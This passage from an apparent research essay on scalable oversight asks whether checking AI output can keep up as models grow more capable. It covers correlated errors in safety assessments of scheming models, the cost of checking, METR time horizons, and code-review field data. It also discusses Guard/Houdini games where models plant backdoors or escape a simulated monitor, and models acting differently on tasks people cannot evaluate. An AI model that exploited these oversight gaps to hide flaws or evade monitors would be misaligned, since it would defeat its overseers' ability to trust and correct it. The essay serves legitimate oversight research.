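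Evaluators can also be trained, but short training helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers only modestly. Years of study would turn some crowdworkers into physicists, at a much higher cost. Training would not help with an argument that even the best-trained people couldn't follow, and nobody knows whether aligning superintelligence will require such an argument.

### Research tasks without clear criteria

Several of these obstacles could arise together if AI agents take over alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which agents and people study each new AI system before its release and combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates how likely the system is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

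Bowkis and colleagues call a research task "fuzzy" if it lacks the clear criteria of a task like proving a theorem. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. They call it hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Adding reviewers who share the same bias would not average out the error.

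The paper's abstract gives four reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI-generated alignment research harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Training favours research that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Solutions may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate.
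- Agents with the same weights, data and training may repeat a mistake across many studies.

The introduction adds a fifth reason, the volume of research, which makes links between studies harder to spot. The paper argues for these reasons but doesn't measure them. The first reason has some support from the experiments in which training made wrong answers more convincing.

### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

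A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound on its own terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any studies there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and then ten studies all clear it. A study with a valid method always clears a harmless model and has a 50% chance of clearing a scheming one. Each study has a 10% chance of using an invalid method, which would clear any model.

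| How the ten studies are related | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Each method could fail independently | 0.25% |
| All ten depend on one assumption, which could be false | 9.2% |

An assessor who wrongly treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 36. More studies that share the same assumption would never bring the risk below 9.1%, but testing the assumption and reducing the chance that it was false to 1% would lower the risk to about 1.1%. In this example, confirming the flaw takes a lot of resources only if the assessor keeps adding such studies instead of testing the assumption.

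Real assessors may not know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues note that two papers using the same technique are easy to link, but that some dependencies appear only when three or more papers are considered together. Selecting a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but the assessor would then have to trust whoever selected them.

Splitting the assessment into smaller questions could help if people judge those questions more reliably than the whole. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether people do judge the smaller questions more reliably in alignment research. They also say that existing methods for splitting questions don't handle correlated uncertainty well when recombining the answers.

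Carlsmith is more optimistic because researchers can check much alignment research with experiments or formal methods. He suggests using AI agents to do much of that work first, including research on how to evaluate the more conceptual questions. He also argues that companies have a reason to work on evaluation problems because these problems will slow other valuable uses of AI.

Researchers could test such proposals on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI assistance with work that specialists can judge. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff, so that the solutions are known but aren't in its training data. These experiments could show whether a method improves people's judgement, but only on problems that somebody has already solved.

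## Does the cost of checking rise faster than the capability gap?

Evaluators can confirm many flaws with enough resources, but they may need more as AI systems improve. The closest studies don't directly measure how the resources needed to catch a fixed share of flaws change. They suggest that the total amount of checking is growing quickly because AI systems take on longer tasks and produce more work, but they don't establish that checking takes a growing share of the time a person would need to do the same work.

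### A testable version of the question

The capability gap is the difference in task skill between the policy and its evaluator. Skill and money have different units, so comparing how fast they grow requires a common scale. One option is task length, the time a skilled person would need to do the task. The checking ratio is the time needed to check the work divided by task length.

The standard of detection also has to stay fixed. Suppose evaluators must catch 80% of flawed outputs while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of sound ones. The question is then whether the checking ratio rises as the policy takes on longer tasks. A simple formula covers the main possibilities:

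checking time = k × T^β

Here T is the task length, k is a constant and β sets how quickly checking time grows. Checking time grows in proportion to task length if β is 1, and faster if β is above 1. The table starts from a 320-minute task that takes 32 minutes to check and shows what happens when tasks become eight times as long. The values of β are illustrative.

| β | Time to check a 2,560-minute task | Checking ratio |
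|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 minutes | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 91 minutes | 3.5% |
| 1 | 256 minutes | 10% |
| 1.2 | 388 minutes | 15% |

The value of β depends on the kind of check. It is near 0 for reading a short formal theorem, which takes the same time however long the proof is. It is near 1 for opening every source in a report. It can be well above 1 if flaws arise from how parts of the work fit together. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 80 parts form 3,160, so comparing every pair would take about 70 times as long for work eight times the size.

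Existing figures can't be combined to estimate β, because a low ratio of checking time to production time may only mean that the evaluators settled for finding a small share of the errors. Experts who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks spent more than an hour comparing two versions of work that takes a professional about seven hours, a ratio of at least 14%. The *BMJ*'s reviewers spent just under two hours on a report of a trial that would take months to run, a ratio below 1%, but they missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

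To measure β, researchers could plant flaws in tasks of several lengths, randomly assign evaluators different amounts of time, and find the shortest time in which evaluators reach the required hit rate. They would also need outputs from older and newer models on the same tasks to tell whether checking takes longer because the tasks are longer or because the flaws are subtler.

### How quickly tasks are getting longer

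METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tracks how long a task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between those two releases.

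If a 320-minute horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 2,560 minutes after a year. If checking still takes 10% as long as the task, the time to check one task at the horizon rises from 32 minutes to 256. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Under METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, checking would take 105 minutes after a year. Under its January estimate of a doubling every 89 days, which covers the period since 2024, checking would take about nine hours.

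The recent pace may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but expects slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. Its author thinks reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, which will fade once that training uses a sizeable share of computing budgets.

METR's measurements are also a limited guide to how much effort checking takes, partly because they cover only software tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

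A model's horizon describes the tasks it can attempt, but people may not assign tasks that long. A company could keep giving a better model 320-minute tasks. Each output would then take no longer to read and would probably have fewer flaws, but finding each flaw would take more time because flaws would be rarer. If a check takes 32 minutes and catches 80% of flawed outputs, finding one flawed output takes an average of 400 minutes when one output in ten is flawed, and 4,000 minutes when one in 100 is.

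### A model of two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI's ability to do work will outgrow people's ability to verify it. In the simpler version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time until the real outcome is known, which may be milliseconds for a program error and years for an investment. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage. People can afford to verify a task when verification costs less than a fixed budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify.

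Suppose AI can cheaply do 30% of tasks, people can afford to verify 60% of all tasks, and whether AI can cheaply do a task is unrelated to whether people can afford to verify it. The table uses these invented numbers to show the effect of more computing power.

| Computing power | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Cheap to automate but too costly to verify | Measurability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
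| Starting level | 30% | 60% | 12% | −30 points |
| Doubled | 60% | 60% | 24% | 0 |
| Quadrupled | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40 points |

The middle row shows a weakness of the gap as a measure. The gap is zero there, even though 24% of tasks are cheap for firms to automate but too expensive for them to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are the source of the risk, but their equation uses the gap to determine how quickly AI systems drift from what people want, so it would predict no drift in the middle row.

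Much of the paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions. It assumes that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. The simpler version also treats wages and the verification budget as given. As computing power grows, the share of automated tasks must therefore approach 100%, while the share people can verify stays the same or falls as they lose practice. The paper doesn't estimate any of these quantities from data.

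In the equations, the effort needed to verify a given task also stays the same as AI improves, apart from the effect of humans losing skill. The gap grows because AI moves into tasks that were always hard to verify, so the model is little help in judging whether training produces subtler flaws.

Catalini and colleagues count feedback delay as a cost separate from working time, because somebody is responsible for the outcome until the result is known. By their measure, an investment that takes ten years to succeed or fail has a high verification cost even if the reviewer spends only an afternoon on it. For a developer with a queue of outputs to check, working time may matter more than the delay.

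In the model, better monitoring can reduce verification costs by shortening the feedback delay, and making firms liable for harm can raise the amount they are willing to spend on checks. Hiring more experienced people lowers the cost per check only if their pay rises more slowly than their speed. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much an hour costs 50% more per check.

### Games between weaker and stronger models

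Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score from Chatbot Arena, then calculated separate Elo scores for its skill as a Guard and as a Houdini. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning.

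| Game | Guard's task | Effect of general ability on the Houdini's skill | Predicted success when the Houdini is 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret enemy among them | Rises, but less than the Guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Little or none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden behaviour in a program | Rises more than the Guard's | 10.0% |
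| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a simulation | Little or none | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. In Wargames, more able Houdinis were hardly better at escaping, so the low figure doesn't show that stronger opponents are much harder to stop. It is more likely low because the Guard was weak and the game was difficult for it.

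In Backdoor Code, more able Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from more able models fooled the Guard no more often. Greater ability did not produce subtler flaws here, but the evidence is limited because the backdoors were simple and many would have been obvious to a person.

The success rates in the table are predictions for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The oversight succeeds only if every stage does. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages from the skill curves they had fitted to the games.

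Splitting the ability gap into stages helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally able Houdini. Suppose that advantage is 600 points, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the Guard's advantage shrinks to 200 points and it wins 76% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, the Guard wins each stage 91% of the time and both 83% of the time. With no advantage at equal ability, the Guard wins 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two.

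These experiments show how success changes with ability, but not how much more time, tools or computing power the Guards would need to restore it. To find out, researchers would have to give the Guards more of these resources and measure the improvement. Suppose each doubling of the Guard's resources added 100 points to its skill. Making up for a 400-point increase in the Houdini's skill would then take four doublings, or 16 times the resources. If each doubling added 200 points, it would take only four times the resources. In this illustration, the resources needed rise exponentially with the gap, but how steeply depends on the points gained per doubling, which Engels and colleagues did not measure.

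All the players were AI models available by early 2025, and the researchers told the Houdinis to behave badly. The results may not apply to human evaluators, current models or unintentional flaws in ordinary work. Chatbot Arena scores also partly reflect which answers people like.

### What happened to code review

The most detailed field evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

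The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table combines these percentages with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

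| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests than in early 2025, but a smaller share of the total. To comment on the same share as before, they would have had to comment on about 121 of the 310 pull requests, nearly twice as many as they did. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewing them as thoroughly would probably have taken even more time.

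The company let human review become less thorough instead of devoting the resources to maintain it. Quality didn't obviously fall. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a prompt bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But these measures can miss security holes, code that is hard to maintain and bugs that surface later, so they don't show that review caught as many flaws as before.

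He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. This is weak evidence that AI-written changes need more checking than human-written changes of the same size, because the time to acceptance includes waiting as well as reviewing, and the AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

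One company that gave its engineers unlimited AI tools may not be typical, but other evidence also suggests that people review much AI-written code lightly:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People were less likely to review changes with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all code.
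- In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of accepted open-source changes by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

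Figures for the time spent reviewing a change are harder to find. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending a change for review and submitting it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. If the Google figure applied there, the time each developer spent getting changes through review would have risen from about 21 hours a month to 44, which is more than a quarter of a normal working month, not counting the reviewers' time.

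Bhati also describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. A shortage of review time could explain part of why releases rose less than code changes, but so could a shortage of testing, coordination or demand for more software, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

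### Is checking easier than producing?

Some researchers expect checking to remain manageable because judging work is usually easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) made this case in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, pointing out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. He expected the same to hold for academic research, including work on AI alignment. He acknowledged exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

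Two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued over how far the principle extends. Wentworth pointed out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a customer doesn't need such a procedure, because they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one.

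A seller can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but a buyer who sees only the product has no practical way to factor it. If the buyer requires the seller to provide the factors too, a computer can check them almost instantly. Evaluators can likewise reject work that comes without the evidence they need, as long as producing that evidence is feasible.

Wentworth worried mainly about adversaries, because someone hiding a security hole needs only one good hiding place, while a defender has to examine the whole program. Christiano answered that a correct claim about a hole is usually easy to confirm, so AI systems can help by pointing holes out. Wentworth doubted that experience supports this, because people who failed to recognise a real flaw would often never learn that it was real.

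Christiano's argument is strongest for confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out, and weaker for establishing that a whole program is free of flaws. Reproducing an attack on curl confirmed one vulnerability, but no comparable demonstration could have shown that curl had no others.

Even when checking is easier than producing, it may take more time than the evaluator has. If a project takes a skilled person 1,000 hours and checking it takes 100, the check takes only 10% as long as the work, but an evaluator with ten hours can't complete it. Conversely, almost anyone has time to check a one-minute task, even if checking it takes three minutes.

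The comparison also changes when a machine produces the work. In the second First Proof round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost about $12 each, while human referees spent about 12 hours on each solution. At $135 an hour, a typical price for expert work through Mercor, refereeing a solution would cost $1,620, or about 140 times as much as producing it. Checking a solution may well have been easier for a mathematician than solving the problem, but it accounted for nearly all the cost.

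Leike said that the difficulty of the tasks unaided people can reliably evaluate doesn't grow with AI progress, and proposed using AI assistants in levels. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, and so on. For example, checking one bug might require a complicated test, and people could need another assistant's help to check that test.

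Such a chain need not take much effort if people check only some of the assistants' work. If each check leads to one further check half the time, the average chain has two checks, but if it always does, the chain never ends. Leike considered how to know when people can trust the assistant an open problem, and he worried that a model might recognise which tasks people couldn't evaluate and behave differently on them.

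### What could bring the cost down

The total cost of human checking is the number of judgements, times the length of each task, times the ratio of checking time to task length, times the hourly price. If tasks become eight times as long in a year, the product of the other three must fall to one-eighth for the total to stay the same. Expert pay hasn't fallen like that, so most of the saving would have to come from making fewer judgements or spending less human time on each.

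The table shows how many months of growth each of three possible savings in checking time would offset, if task length doubles every four months and checking time otherwise grows in proportion.

| Change | Reduction in human time | Growth offset |
|---|---|---|
| AI critiques of summaries, as measured in 2022 | 35% | 2.5 months |
| Reading formal theorems instead of refereeing every proof, in the earlier illustration | 92% | 14 months |
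| Collecting 1,000 judgements instead of 100,000, for the same time each | 99% | 27 months |

These savings are one-off, because a developer who cuts the number of judgements from 100,000 to 1,000 can't keep repeating the cut. Needing fewer labels also helps only with training, not with checking the outputs people go on to use.

Tools can keep saving time if they stop human time from growing with the task. Formal proof comes closest to doing this, but software tests don't do it automatically. Bhati cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which AI agents wrote tests about as often on problems they failed to solve as on those they solved. Many of those tests only displayed a program's behaviour without checking whether it was right. As a program and its set of tests grow, someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the program.

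AI assistance is the most promising way for checking to keep up with capability on tasks that have no formal check, because the assistant can improve at the same pace as the model being checked. But it adds expense. At the company studied by He et al., spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, though much of that presumably went to writing code rather than reviewing it. AI reviews could still cost far less than the human hours they replace.

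The more serious uncertainty is whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes as the model they check. If they do, an AI review uses resources but adds little protection. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for such shared errors in their model, but they assume its size rather than measure it.

In Litvak's experiment with psychology papers, different models missed partly different errors, which gives some reason to expect a smaller penalty when the models differ. But he planted those errors himself. A closer test would use expert-confirmed mistakes from the policy's own work and compare how many a copy of the policy catches with how many an unrelated model of similar ability catches.
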